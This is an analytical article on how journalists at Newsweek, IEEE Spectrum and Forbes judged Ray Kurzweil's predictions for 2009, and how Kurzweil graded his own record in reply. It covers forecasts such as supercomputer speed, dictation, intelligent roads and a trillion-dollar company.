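# Press critiques of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

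## What Kurzweil predicted for 2009

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor, author and futurist. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie, one of his critics, credits him with the first optical scanner that could read print in any typeface, a reading machine for the blind and widely used speech-recognition systems. Since 1990 Kurzweil has also written books about where technology is heading. The ninth chapter of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is titled "2009" and describes life in that year. When 2009 came, journalists at Newsweek, IEEE Spectrum and later Forbes compared the chapter with reality and judged it loosely worded, often wrong, or both. Kurzweil replied that most of it had come true.

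Kurzweil dates the writing of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to the mid to late 1990s. Parts of it date from May 1998 or later, since an endnote to the 2009 chapter cites a New York Times story from that month, so the forecasts looked about eleven years ahead. Further chapters cover 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the contents list of the Penguin edition (2000) includes a "Time line" at the back.

### The law of accelerating returns

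Kurzweil based his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his thesis that the capacity and price-performance of information technology grow exponentially and predictably. Price-performance is how much computing, storage or transmission a dollar buys.

Kurzweil explained his reasoning in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, so better tools speed up the making of still better ones. Capability therefore multiplies by a constant factor in each period instead of growing by a constant amount. He adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more money and effort into computing as it becomes more cost-effective, and the growth rate itself rises. Any single technique, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil claims that another then takes over and exponential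 growth continues.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing speed per $1,000 in constant dollars. By his reading, that figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. *I, Robot* (2009), Daniel Lyons's Newsweek article, illustrates why this matters to a forecaster by comparing counting with doubling. Starting from 1, the tenth number is 10 when counting and 512 when doubling.

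In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), a long defense of his record, Kurzweil wrote that the law does not apply outside information technology and that nobody can predict which company, project or technical standard will win in the market. Only a few sentences in the chapter on 2009 follow directly from the law. The clearest are the two about raw computing power, for which Kurzweil gives his calculations in the endnotes.

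Kurzweil began with a 1998 personal computer that cost about $1,000 and performed about 150 million instructions per second. Eleven annual doublings would raise that to roughly 300 billion. He reckoned that an instruction does less work than a "calculation", so he reduced the figure to about 100 billion calculations per second. He made a separate projection from a 1997 machine built to run artificial neural networks, which performed 1 billion connection calculations per second for each $1,000. Twelve doublings would raise that to about 4 trillion. He assumed that computers in 2009 would routinely do both kinds of work. If a quarter of that work were neural, $1,000 would buy about a trillion calculations per second. The largest supercomputers were 20,000 times as powerful as a $1,000 machine, so he multiplied by 20,000 to get 20 million billion calculations per second, which was also his estimate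 for the human brain.

Almost all of that trillion comes from the neural-network share. Without it, the same arithmetic gives 100 billion for the personal computer and 2 million billion for the supercomputer, a tenth of the published figures. So even the most mathematical forecast in the chapter depends on both the doubling and a guess about how engineers would design computers.

Most of the other predictions follow even less directly from the law. Even if computing power doubles every year, people will dictate their letters only if somebody also writes software that works, sells it at an affordable price, and finds customers who would rather talk than type. Charles Johnson, who reprinted the whole chapter in *Claim Chowder* (2009) on his blog, Rad Geek People's Daily, thought Kurzweil had more than once wrongly assumed that customers would prefer the new technology. Johnson observed that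 plenty of people booked travel online by 2009, but none of them did it by chatting with an animated agent, because an ordinary travel website was quicker.

### A description without a list

The 2009 chapter takes up pages 189 to 201 of the book. After a short preamble, Kurzweil announces that "It is now 2009" and writes in the present tense under ten headings: the computer itself, education, disabilities, communication, business and economics, politics and society, the arts, warfare, health and medicine, and philosophy. He attaches no probabilities to his predictions and, apart from the computing figures, gives few numbers: a dozen computers per person, more than a hundred per household, a student's computer weighing less than a pound, half of all transactions taking place online, and a company worth a trillion dollars.

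Kurzweil did not number his predictions, so anyone who wants to score them must first divide the prose into separate claims. He counted 108 predictions in January 2010 and 147 in the long report. The opening lines show how much the total depends on how the text is divided. In one sentence, he wrote that people mainly use portable computers and that these have become much lighter and thinner, which he counted as two predictions in the report. In the next, he wrote that personal computers come in many sizes and shapes and are commonly built into clothing and jewelry. He counted that sentence as one prediction, although it also contains two claims, one much safer than the other.

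Repetition also makes the predictions harder to count. Kurzweil describes the shift from typing to dictation under computers, under education, where students create most text by speaking, and under the arts, where writers use voice-activated word processors. If dictation failed to catch on, that could count as one miss or three. Other sentences describe things staying as they were, saying that computers still fail the Turing test (a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation), teachers still stand in front of classes, and the United States is still the leading military power. A generous scorer would count each of these as a success. Kurzweil also includes jokes, such as a poll in which the most popular personalities for computer assistants are a waitress from Harvard Square and a stripper from New Orleans.

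The chapter closes with a conversation between Kurzweil and Molly, an imagined reader living in 2009. When he asks how his predictions have done, she answers "Not very well" and complains that the translating telephones keep making mistakes. She also tells him that he was too cautious about cancer, because new drugs have "eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer". Kurzweil replies that he was not willing to predict that. It is debatable whether the book makes this prediction, since the main text claims only that bioengineered treatments have reduced the toll from cancer and heart disease.

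### The wording of the disputed predictions

Most of the later argument was about eleven of the predictions, which fall into three kinds. In some, Kurzweil gave a measurable quantity. In others, he said only that something would exist or be in use. In the rest, he predicted how prevalent something would be, using terms like "common", "routine" or "the majority".

| Subject | Wording in the 2009 chapter | Kind of claim |
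|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | "20 million billion calculations per second" | Quantity |
| Trillion-dollar company | "has surpassed a trillion dollars in market capitalization" | Quantity |
| Economy | "continuous economic expansion and prosperity" | Quantity |
| Computers per person | "People typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies" | Quantity |
| Eyeglass displays | "Computer displays built into eyeglasses are also used" | Existence |
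| Intelligent roads | "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" | Existence |
| Clothing and jewelry | "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings" | Prevalence |
| Dictation | "The majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition" | Prevalence |
| Chips | "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" | Prevalence |
| Translating telephones | "commonly used for many language pairs" | Prevalence |
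| Flying weapons | "Many of these flying weapons are the size of small birds, or smaller" | Prevalence |

Kurzweil's quantitative predictions are the easiest to check, though some are harder than others. Market capitalization is public, so anyone can check whether a trillion-dollar company existed at the end of 2009. Kurzweil's clue to its location was that it lay west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon line, the old boundary between Pennsylvania and Maryland. Extended to the Pacific, that line runs north of Silicon Valley, so the clue fits Microsoft, near Seattle, but not the firms in Silicon Valley. Growth figures are public too, but Kurzweil qualified his prediction of continuous expansion with "Despite occasional corrections" and did not say how deep a slump could be and still count as a correction. Whether people had a dozen computers each depends on what counts as a computer.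 If every microprocessor does, a phone, a camera and a headset already contain several. In the same sentence, Kurzweil also predicted that the dozen machines would be joined in a "body LAN", a small network around one person, which is much harder to satisfy than the number.

Very little would count as a miss for the existence claims. Kurzweil writes only that eyeglass displays "are also used", without specifying how many people use them or for what. In an endnote, he mentions that a Seattle company, Microvision, was already selling a display that projected images onto the retina, mainly to the military for its pilots. Taken literally, the prediction was arguably true before the book came out. He probably meant more than that, since he cites the company's hope of a consumer version before 2000 in the same note. The prediction about intelligent roads is slightly more specific. Drivers on these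 highways can "sit back and relax" while the car follows sensors in the road, but local roads are still mostly conventional. The contrast suggests a network of long-distance highways, and a single test track would be a poor match for it.

The largest group of predictions concerns how widespread something would be, and these are hard to score when they set no threshold. "The majority of text" means more than half, so a survey of how people write could test that claim, but "commonly" sets no such threshold. Kurzweil wrote that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use and that a transition from single-layer chips would be under way. A market share of either 10 or 70 percent could fit that description. He was more definite about translating telephones, adding in the next sentence that translation would be a routine capability of the personal computer that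 doubles as a phone. He also paired his prediction of bird-sized weapons with a claim that unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare, and a scorer could accept the second claim while rejecting the first.

The date is also imprecise. The title and first line of the description give the year as 2009, but in the preamble Kurzweil refers to the first decade of the century, and he later maintained that he had made his predictions by decade.

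Several of these sentences changed as people repeated them. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a review from March 1999, said the translating telephone would be "perfected" within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with Molly's complaints about hers. Lyons converted the supercomputer figure into 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion floating-point operations per second. Floating-point operations are a standard measure of scientific computing, but Kurzweil had mostly been counting neural-network connections. Kurzweil did not dispute the conversion and argued in petaflops himself. He also misquoted his own book when defending the prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards. He gave what he called the full quotation, about devices that "make phone calls, access the Web", but the chapter has "communication facilities similar to cellular phones, pagers, and web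 surfers". The meaning is close, and the passage does come just before the line about keyboards, so his point about context holds.

Forbes used yet another wording. The blog of the journal The New Atlantis covered the Forbes article and quoted its item on the economy, in which accelerating returns "have resulted in continued economic expansion". That sentence comes from the Time line at the back of Kurzweil's book. The 2009 chapter makes the same forecast but adds a proviso about occasional corrections.

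### Chronology of the exchange

- **May 2009:** Newsweek publishes Lyons's profile of Kurzweil, online on 16 May and in the issue of 25 May, with a sidebar that sorts some of the predictions into true and false. Kurzweil answers in a letter to the editor.
- **January 2010:** Michael Anissimov, who writes the blog Accelerating Future, lists seven predictions for 2009 that seem to him wrong. Kurzweil replies by letter and promises an analysis of every prediction.
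- **October 2010:** This is the date on the cover of that analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Kurzweil was still revising it afterwards, because he mentions a product that Samsung announced in December 2010.
- **December 2010:** IEEE Spectrum carries Rennie's critique, written before Kurzweil had released the analysis. Kurzweil objects, in particular to the word "foolproof". On 30 December the magazine explains that an editor had inserted the word after Rennie last saw the text.
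- **March 2012:** Alex Knapp reviews the predictions in Forbes and finds most of them wrong, according to The New Atlantis. Kurzweil sends a rebuttal, which Knapp posts on his blog.

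## The journalists' case and Kurzweil's replies

The journalists' two main charges were that many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were wrong and that he had worded the predictions so loosely that hardly anything could prove them wrong. Both charges can be true of a set of more than a hundred predictions, but not of the same prediction, because one too vague to be proved wrong cannot also be plainly false. Lyons in Newsweek and Knapp in Forbes mostly called the predictions wrong. Rennie in IEEE Spectrum mostly complained about loopholes and added that many people had seen the clear successes coming.

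### Newsweek's list of misses

In *I, Robot*, Lyons credits Kurzweil with predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. He calls many of the other predictions "wildly, laughably wrong" and gives five examples. The economy had not boomed right through to 2009, and no American company was worth a trillion dollars. The fastest supercomputer had only just passed one petaflop, whereas Kurzweil had predicted 20. Cars did not steer themselves using sensors in the highway, and speech recognition was not in widespread use. Kurzweil told Lyons that he "was off by a few years" on the cars and the speech recognition. On the supercomputer, he said he regarded all of Google as one giant machine that could manage 20 petaflops.

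In his letter to the editor, Kurzweil did not address the economy or the trillion-dollar company. He objected mainly to the sidebar, "Kurzweil's Crystal Ball", which marked three predictions true and a larger number false. Newsweek had marked the prediction about computers in clothing and jewelry false. Kurzweil answered that people now carried computers in shirt pockets and on belt loops, wore iPod nanos as pins and had computers in their hearing aids. He also argued that most portable computers did lack keyboards, because music players, cameras and phones were portable computers. He conceded that deaf people did not yet commonly carry machines that turn speech into text, though he expected such products soon.

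In the letter, Kurzweil defended the supercomputer forecast differently. He no longer mentioned Google and instead pointed out that IBM was already building Sequoia, a 20-petaflop machine due to start work in 2012. This effectively concedes that the forecast was wrong and disputes only by how much. The best machine of 2009 had about a twentieth of the power he had predicted, but the miss looks much smaller when measured in years. If computing power doubles every year, as Kurzweil assumed, a twentyfold gap closes in a little over four years, and IBM's schedule implied three. The forecast was wrong, but "laughably" seems harsh for one made eleven years ahead.

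An error of a few years also matters by Kurzweil's own standard. In his long report, he says that he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. Rennie took up this point, observing that anyone who had launched a product expecting "cybernetic chauffeurs" or widespread speech translation could be in trouble. Kurzweil replies that his critics never accuse him of being a few years off, but of being wrong by decades or centuries. Lyons, however, asked only what had happened by 2009.

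Kurzweil later conceded that he was wrong to predict a trillion-dollar company west of the Mississippi for 2009. He called the prediction a somewhat tongue-in-cheek reference to Microsoft, whose market value had passed half a trillion dollars in 2000 but had since fallen to about a quarter of a trillion. He joked that PetroChina, a Beijing company that briefly reached a trillion in 2007, was also west of the Mississippi.

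### Whether the successes were obvious

Lyons dismissed Kurzweil's successful prediction about the Internet by asking, "Who didn't think the Internet was going to catch on?" "Virtually everyone," Kurzweil replied. He had written the forecast in the mid to late 1980s, when the ARPAnet, the Internet's military-funded forerunner, connected only a few thousand scientists. He said that people thought the forecast radical then, and that they typically called his predictions obvious once they had come true. The technology site io9 countered in *Can Ray Kurzweil's Rosy Predictions Stand Up To Fact-Checking?* that many college campuses, and even some high schools, were already online in the late 1980s.

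Rennie made the same objection at greater length. The forecast comes from Kurzweil's first book on the future, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), so it does not count toward the 2009 score, but admirers often cite it as proof of his foresight. Kurzweil wrote that people would carry portable computers with wireless links to international networks of libraries and databases. Rennie grants that this looks impressive beside World Bank estimates that the number of people online grew from 2 million in 1990 to 124 million in 2000. But he argues that the idea of a society using networked computers for everyday tasks took little foresight, because the French were already doing so.

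In 1981 the French government began giving telephone subscribers free terminals for Minitel, a paid online service. People used it to look up phone numbers, book trains and flights, order goods and leave messages. Rennie quotes a New York Times article from September 1987 that reported almost three million terminals in use. In the United States, a trade association counted 40 online services with 750,000 customers that year, and hobbyists ran hundreds of electronic bulletin boards, perhaps thousands. Computer networks had also appeared in fiction. William Gibson popularized the word "cyberspace" in *Neuromancer* (1984), and has said that he knew nothing about computers when he wrote it.

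This evidence makes it hard to maintain that "virtually everyone" failed to see an online society coming. Yet some of Rennie's evidence helps Kurzweil. The same New York Times article opened with a lament that the vision of Americans reading news and paying bills on home computers had "proved illusory". Rennie takes this to mean that people had already imagined such a society and begun to doubt it. It also suggests that forecasting success in the American market was somewhat bold in 1987. Kurzweil was also describing a portable, wireless machine, whereas a Minitel terminal was connected to a telephone line. Rennie thinks the earlier visions discredit only the praise for the forecast's originality, not the forecast itself.

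*Kurzweil Part 2* (2011), a blog post that welcomed Rennie's article, extends the complaint to the 2009 chapter. It cites the disappearance of cables and the $1,000 computer performing a trillion calculations per second as things "everyone was predicting". The criticism is fair for the cables. Anyone could have expected faster computers too, but Kurzweil gave a specific figure that could have turned out wrong.

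### Computers that "disappear"

Rennie opens his article with Kurzweil's talk at the TED conference in February 2005. "By 2010 computers will disappear," Kurzweil told the audience, because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and the environment. Marcott also records the claim in *Prediction*, a post for MIT's alumni association.

Rennie says the prediction is false if read literally, since computers had not vanished by 2010. He also considers a looser reading, that phones, tablets, cars and even key chains would take over work that had once needed a computer. That was true in 2010, but it was already true when Kurzweil spoke. Microsoft had released pocket and tablet versions of Windows in 2000 and 2001, and the Treo and BlackBerry smartphones had followed in 2002. Much of the audience may have been carrying such a device. Rennie says this leaves only a forecast that digital gadgets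 would become smarter, smaller and more popular.

Kurzweil made nearly the same prediction in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), writing that computers arriving at the beginning of the next decade would be "essentially invisible". In his report, he marks the prediction correct. To show that much had changed, he says that computers in the early 2000s were "still relatively bulky devices carried under your arm". Rennie's list of products is evidence against this, and elsewhere in the report Kurzweil describes the portable computers of the 1990s in almost the same words. He also cites market research that found about 500 million processors in wearable products in 2009, but only about 25 million of them were in clothing.

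Kurzweil could also have meant something between Rennie's two readings, that by 2010 most people would do most of their computing on devices they no longer thought of as computers. That would have been a real forecast in 2005, and a survey could have tested it. But he did not say so, and a reader who wants to score the prediction has to choose the threshold.

Rennie also gives little weight to the most definite part of the talk, in which Kurzweil promised images written directly to the retina and full-immersion virtual reality. Kurzweil later admitted that readers could take a similar prediction in the book, about retinal displays, to mean that the displays would be in common use, which was "not yet the case". He still graded that prediction "essentially correct". The charge of vagueness therefore fits the prediction that computers would disappear, but the prediction about retinal images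 was wrong if he meant that they would be part of everyday life.

### True statements joined to doubtful ones

Rennie writes that Kurzweil "got a lot right" in the 2009 chapter, but complains that he kept attaching a doubtful claim to a sound one, so that the result resembles the world seen through a fish-eye lens. The chapter opens with an uncontroversial prediction of lighter portable computers. It then puts computers in rings and earrings, gives the smallest ones high-resolution displays, and has people wearing or keeping around them a dozen machines joined in a network. Even if anything with a microprocessor counts as a computer and a chip-enabled credit card counts as a body ornament, Rennie doubts that many people had a dozen on them, or that much was networked beyond a phone and its earpiece.

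Kurzweil defends the figure of a dozen computers by imagining someone at a desk, with a phone, a camera and a headset in their pockets and a notebook computer and a printer within reach. He counts "close to a dozen" because several of these devices contain more than one processor. This is a reasonable way to read "on and around their bodies". His defense of computers embedded in clothing is weaker. One of his examples is a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, but gadgets carried in pockets are not embedded in the jacket. A better example is a running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole that adjusts its firmness. The shoe shows that such clothing existed, but not that computers were "commonly" embedded in clothing, as he had predicted.

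Rennie finds the same mixture in the passages on education. Kurzweil was right that schools would use more technology and that distance learning would grow. He also predicted that students would work mainly by voice and stylus on computers weighing less than a pound, and that software would do much of the teaching while teachers looked after motivation and well-being. Kurzweil concedes part of this in his report. He marks the voice and stylus prediction only partially correct, and he says that schools were still a few years from relying on software to teach, although he grades that prediction as essentially correct.

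In an endnote to the cancer passage, Kurzweil cites a front-page New York Times story from May 1998 about angiogenesis inhibitors, drugs meant to cut off a tumor's blood supply. Rennie says science writers remember the story as a notorious example of hype. In the dialogue, Molly, the imagined reader, credits these drugs with beating most cancers, and Kurzweil disowns the prediction. Rennie remarks, "Talk about having it both ways." He has a point, since the dialogue lets Kurzweil air the bold forecast without being answerable for it. But a scorer can hardly mark him down for a prediction he explicitly declined to make.

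Rennie's best argument is that Kurzweil switches between loose and literal readings to defend his predictions. In his letter to the blogger Anissimov, Kurzweil asked reviewers to avoid "myopic interpretations". Yet he defended his prediction about eyeglass displays by insisting on its exact wording, which did not say that they would be common. He reads "embedded" and "computer" broadly, but "are also used" literally. Each reading is defensible by itself, but few predictions can fail if their author can choose whichever reading suits him.

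Rennie calls Kurzweil's genius "beyond dispute", thinks it fair to allow some latitude on dates, and considers him highly insightful about how technologies will combine, especially in the near term. The Long Now Foundation, whose website hosts a public bet by Kurzweil about machine intelligence, recommended Rennie's article and praised Kurzweil for making his predictions in public and Rennie for checking them.

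The correction in IEEE Spectrum reveals only that Kurzweil's objection to the article began with the word "foolproof" and emphasized it. An editor had inserted the word, so Kurzweil had a fair grievance against the magazine, but not against Rennie, whose argument is just as strong without it. Lyons did use the word in 2009, when he wrote that Kurzweil claimed a "foolproof, data-driven methodology", and Kurzweil did not object to it in his letter to Newsweek.

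### The Forbes review

Knapp's article, "Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2009 Were Mostly Inaccurate" (20 March 2012), judged 12 of those predictions. This account of the article relies on The New Atlantis, which quotes one of Knapp's verdicts, and on Kurzweil's reply, which Forbes published the next day. The blog 33rd Square reprinted much of the reply in *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012). Kurzweil called Knapp's analysis "idiosyncratic and biased" and cited the report in which he had scored himself at 86 percent. The New Atlantis faulted him for not mentioning that he had written that report. This criticism is a little unfair, because he calls it "my report" later in the reply.

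Knapp judged the prediction of continued economic expansion "Wrong in every way." The New Atlantis quotes him arguing that the technology bubble burst soon after the prediction, that a decade of stagnation followed, and that better computing arguably made possible the financial instruments behind the crash. "In every way" goes too far, because figures reproduced in Kurzweil's report show that inflation-adjusted American output grew every year from 1999 to 2008, fell in 2009, and ended the period about a fifth higher. But in the same table, output per person grows by less than 1 percent a year on average and falls in both 2008 and 2009, which is weak support for "continuous economic expansion and prosperity". Kurzweil marks the forecast correct because of his proviso about occasional corrections, but that proviso is missing from the Time line version that Knapp judged.

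Kurzweil had predicted that people would create the majority of text by dictation. Knapp called this "not even close", while Kurzweil rated it partially correct. Kurzweil replied that people very commonly dictated messages and emails to their phones, and that speaking to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, also creates text. "Text is text," he wrote. These examples do not show that most text was dictated, and the Siri app also first came out in February 2010, after the year the forecast covered. Kurzweil admits in his report that dictation had not reached a majority, and he marks the chapter's other version of the claim, in the passage on education, as wrong.

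Kurzweil predicted that human musicians would "routinely jam with cybernetic musicians". Some accompaniment software had impressed Knapp, who still marked the prediction wrong, and Kurzweil replied by citing the video game *Guitar Hero*. The game is a poor example because players press buttons in time with an existing song. Kurzweil's report gives a better example, software whose rhythm tracks adjust to the person playing. The prediction's wording leaves open whether musicians used such software "routinely" and whether it deserves to be called a musician.

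Knapp also marked as wrong the claim that bioengineered treatments had reduced the toll from cancer and heart disease. Kurzweil accused him of narrowing bioengineering to gene therapy, and offered stem-cell treatment for damaged hearts and cancer drugs matched to genetic triggers as counterexamples. He is right that the term is broader than gene therapy, but the prediction also requires that these treatments reduced deaths. In his report, Kurzweil shows that American cancer deaths fell from about 201 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 178 in 2007. He names better imaging as a major reason and says that the effects of the new genetic drugs will show up in statistics after 2007. Deaths from heart disease also fell, which he credits to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, only some of which he counts as early bioengineering. He has not shown that bioengineering caused much of the decline in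 either disease.

Kurzweil had already marked his prediction about self-driving cars wrong, and in the reply he argued only that he had not been very wrong. He noted that Google's cars had covered more than 200,000 miles in California traffic, four driverless vans had traveled from Italy to China, and Nevada had issued rules for driverless cars. He also recalled that people in the late 1990s thought the idea was crazy. The evidence is impressive, but it supports a different forecast, because Kurzweil had predicted sensors in the highway and Google put them in the car.

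Kurzweil also told Knapp that his predictions about the capacity and price-performance of information technology had been "very accurate". He has a good case on the $1,000 computer, because a graphics card costing about $500 could peak at 0.9 trillion calculations per second. But his supercomputer forecast, which comes from the same calculation, missed by a factor of about 20.

### Which charge fits which prediction

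| Prediction | Better charge | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 20-petaflop supercomputer | Wrong | Kurzweil gave a number, and the fastest machines fell far short of it |
| Trillion-dollar company | Wrong | No company fitted the description he intended |
| Intelligent roads | Wrong | Drivers had no such highways to use |
| Dictation | Wrong | "Majority" sets a threshold, and dictation did not reach it |
| Economic expansion | Depends on the version | The chapter has an escape clause and the Time line does not |
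| Eyeglass displays | Too loose | A handful of users would satisfy "are also used" |
| Clothing and jewelry | Too loose | The result turns on "embedded" and "commonly" |
| A dozen computers | Too loose | The count depends on what qualifies as a computer |
| Jamming musicians | Too loose | Kurzweil did not define "routinely" or "cybernetic musicians" |
| Bioengineered treatments | Too loose | Any reduction counts, and its cause is hard to isolate |

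Lyons's article was better than Newsweek's sidebar at choosing predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. Most of his five examples meet that test, and the three predictions that Kurzweil eventually marked wrong concern subjects on Lyons's list: spoken text, self-driving cars and the trillion-dollar company. The sidebar also marked computers in clothing and jewelry as false. Kurzweil could easily reply to that, because the prediction was worded loosely enough to include the hearing aids and iPods he cited.

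A loosely worded prediction can still be wrong, however. Rennie called it "simply wrong" to insist that three-dimensional chips were already widespread, although Kurzweil had said only that they were "commonly used". Common use has no exact threshold, but a niche product falls short of it. Rennie was therefore right to write that most of the predictions "border on the unfalsifiable" rather than that they are unfalsifiable.

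## How Kurzweil graded the predictions

Kurzweil graded the 2009 chapter twice, and the first set of grades came out of an argument with the blogger Michael Anissimov. In a January 2010 post on Accelerating Future, Anissimov listed seven predictions that seemed wrong to him. He admired Kurzweil but thought futurists should be accountable for their statements. In a passage IEEE Spectrum later quoted, he complained that he had not yet seen Kurzweil "straight-up admit that he was wrong".

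Kurzweil replied on 17 January that he had made 108 predictions for 2009 and that it was wrong to single out seven. He wrote that 89 were entirely correct by the end of 2009 and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He called three partially correct, two about ten years off, and one, which he said was tongue in cheek anyway, "just wrong".

Kurzweil was accusing Anissimov of selection bias, meaning that the seven predictions Anissimov examined were not representative of the whole set. He had a point, because if all seven had failed and everything else had come true, he would still have scored 93.5 percent. But a high total could not show that Anissimov was wrong about any of the seven, and nobody could check the total yet because Kurzweil had not published the list it was based on.

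### From 108 predictions to 147

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil grades and discusses 147 predictions for 2009, one at a time.

| Grade | Letter, January 2010 | Long report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89 (82.4%) | 115 (78.2%) |
| Essentially correct | 13 (12.0%) | 12 (8.2%) |
| Partially correct | 3 (2.8%) | 17 (11.6%) |
| About ten years off | 2 (1.9%) | Not used as a separate grade |
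| Wrong | 1 (0.9%) | 3 (2.0%) |
| Total | 108 | 147 |
| Correct or essentially correct | 102 (94.4%) | 127 (86.4%) |

Kurzweil does not explain the new total, either in his overview or in his entries on the 2009 predictions. The chapter had not changed, so he must have divided it into smaller predictions or counted sentences he had left out before. He must also have regraded, merged or dropped at least one of the original 13 "essentially correct" predictions, because only 12 remain. The total grew by 39, with 25 more successes and 14 more "partially correct" predictions, so the second tally is less favorable to him than the first.

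The three failures were probably the same in the letter and the long report. In the letter, Kurzweil counted two predictions as about ten years off and one as a joke. In the long report, he marks the intelligent roads "Wrong (about ten years off)", which keeps the old label as a comment. He also marks wrong the prediction that "most textual language is created by speaking", but adds that this might plausibly come true within ten years. The third is the trillion-dollar company, which he again calls tongue in cheek. If these are the same three, he dropped the milder label without giving either of the first two predictions a better grade.

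The way he divided the text raises the score in some places and lowers it in others. He counts as correct three separate predictions that computers would still be poor at conveying touch, one about games, one about virtual sex and one about virtual reality in general. He also gets three correct predictions from a passage on buying, renting and sharing digital media. But his entry on intelligent assistants combines several claims about software with the poll about the waitress and the stripper, and it counts as only one "partially correct".

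Kurzweil gives three different grades to his predictions about dictation. In the sections on computers and education, he predicts that people will create most text by speaking, but he marks this partially correct in the first and wrong in the second. In the section on the arts, he predicts only that writers "use voice-activated word processing", and he marks this correct. The looser wording justifies that grade, but it is harder to see why the other two differ. The computing version adds that dictation software would be more accurate than human transcriptionists, which might have earned it partial credit, but he does not give that as his reason.

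Kurzweil's results also vary by subject. He marks 18 of 20 predictions about the arts entirely correct, and 18 of 20 about communication, but only 19 of 26 about computers and 12 of 19 about business. This is a little surprising for a forecaster whose theory is about computing. One reason is that many of the predictions about the arts were easy to fulfill, such as that people who are not musicians can create music, while those about computers include speakers that place sound anywhere in a room and machines built atom by atom.

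He also does well on disabilities, with nine of ten predictions correct, and in six of those nine entries he cites products from companies he founded. One prediction was a palm-sized machine that reads print aloud to blind people, which his company K-NFB Reading Technology brought to market in 2008. The prediction came true regardless of who built the machine, but Kurzweil could help make it happen, which he could not do with highways.

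### The allowance for being late

Kurzweil counts the 12 "essentially correct" predictions as successes, and his case for doing so is better than his critics acknowledged. The book's forecasts are for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, so a technology that arrived in 2011 is much closer to his forecast for 2009 than to the one for 2019. By that reasoning he could have counted predictions that came true almost five years late, but he allowed himself about two.

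The grade also rests on Kurzweil's complaint that his critics had said the technologies would take decades or centuries, or would never arrive. If a technology arrives two years late, marking his forecast simply "wrong" would hide that he was nearly right and his critics were badly wrong.

He illustrates this with a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil was making, a computer character called Ramona fails the test in 2029, so Kapor wins the bet, but she passes it in 2033. Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was correct, given that Kapor had never argued for 2033. The four-year error would be twice the allowance Kurzweil gave himself for 2009, but slightly smaller as a proportion of the forecast period, which was 27 years for the bet and about eleven for the 2009 chapter.

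This is convincing as a defense of his general outlook, but less so as a rule for scoring, because Kurzweil explained his allowance for the 2009 predictions only after 2009 was over. In the bet, the money would go to a foundation of Kapor's choice because the two men had settled the date beforehand. Kurzweil's 2010 grade also depended partly on further forecasts of his own. He could already report that most purchases of music, books and games no longer involved a physical object, which he said had become largely true that year. For other predictions, he relied on products that companies had announced but not delivered.

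Kurzweil graded the supercomputer prediction "essentially correct" because IBM planned to deliver the 20-petaflop Sequoia in 2011 and start it up in 2012. In his March 2012 reply to Forbes, reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions*, he defined the grade more exactly, as applying to predictions that came true in 2010 or 2011. A machine due to start work in 2012 does not meet that test, yet he still reported 12 essentially correct predictions. Either he had not rechecked them or he was counting delivery as success.

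The allowance adds only about eight percentage points to Kurzweil's score. Without it, he still scores 78 percent, based on the 115 predictions he marked correct with no allowance.

### Four disputed grades

One of the 115 predictions was that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". In his overview, Kurzweil writes that computers are now "embedded in shirt pockets". In the entry for the prediction, he changes this to "commonly found in shirt pockets", which is true but no longer supports the prediction. He names some products with built-in electronics, including Bluetooth sunglasses and a jacket with iPod controls in the sleeve. None of them is a ring or an earring, although the prediction mentions both.

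He was stricter about the prediction that deaf people would "commonly use" portable machines that turn speech into text. He marked it partially correct, in part because such use was not yet common. By the same standard, the prediction about computers in clothing and jewelry was partially correct at best.

Kurzweil graded his prediction that each person would have a dozen computers "on and around" their body as essentially correct. He counted the devices in a person's pockets and on their desk, then added that new chips have two, four or eight cores (separate processing units) and counted each core as a computer. By that count, three devices with four cores each make a dozen. Calling a core a computer is defensible, but it does not fit the rest of the prediction, in which a small network around the body links the dozen machines, because cores on a single chip do not need such a network to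 communicate.

Kurzweil also graded the related prediction of more than a hundred computers per household essentially correct, but this grade has a similar problem. He cites an estimate of about 30 embedded computers in the average home and adds about three dozen for a car. That makes about 66, so he needs a second car or a luxury model to reach 100. He had also written that most of these computers would be in appliances and built-in communication systems, which does not seem to describe cars.

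Kurzweil narrowed his claim about three-dimensional chips but kept the grade. He told Anissimov in January 2010 that "many if not most semiconductors fabricated today" were 3D chips. In the long report, he says this only of most chips made for image sensors and MEMS, which are microscopic mechanical devices. Rennie answered the broader claim in IEEE Spectrum with a 2008 survey by the market research firm Yole Développement, which projected that by 2015 three-dimensional devices would make up about 25 percent of the memory market and only about 6 percent of the rest.

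As evidence that the technology is on its way, Kurzweil cites a forecast that stacked chips connected by vertical wires through the silicon would make up 6 percent of the whole semiconductor market in 2015. The share for all stacked chips could be higher, but the forecast is still weak support for the claim that such chips were in common use in 2009. The second half of his prediction, that a transition from single-layer chips was under way, is much better supported. "Partially correct" would have been a fair grade for the whole prediction.

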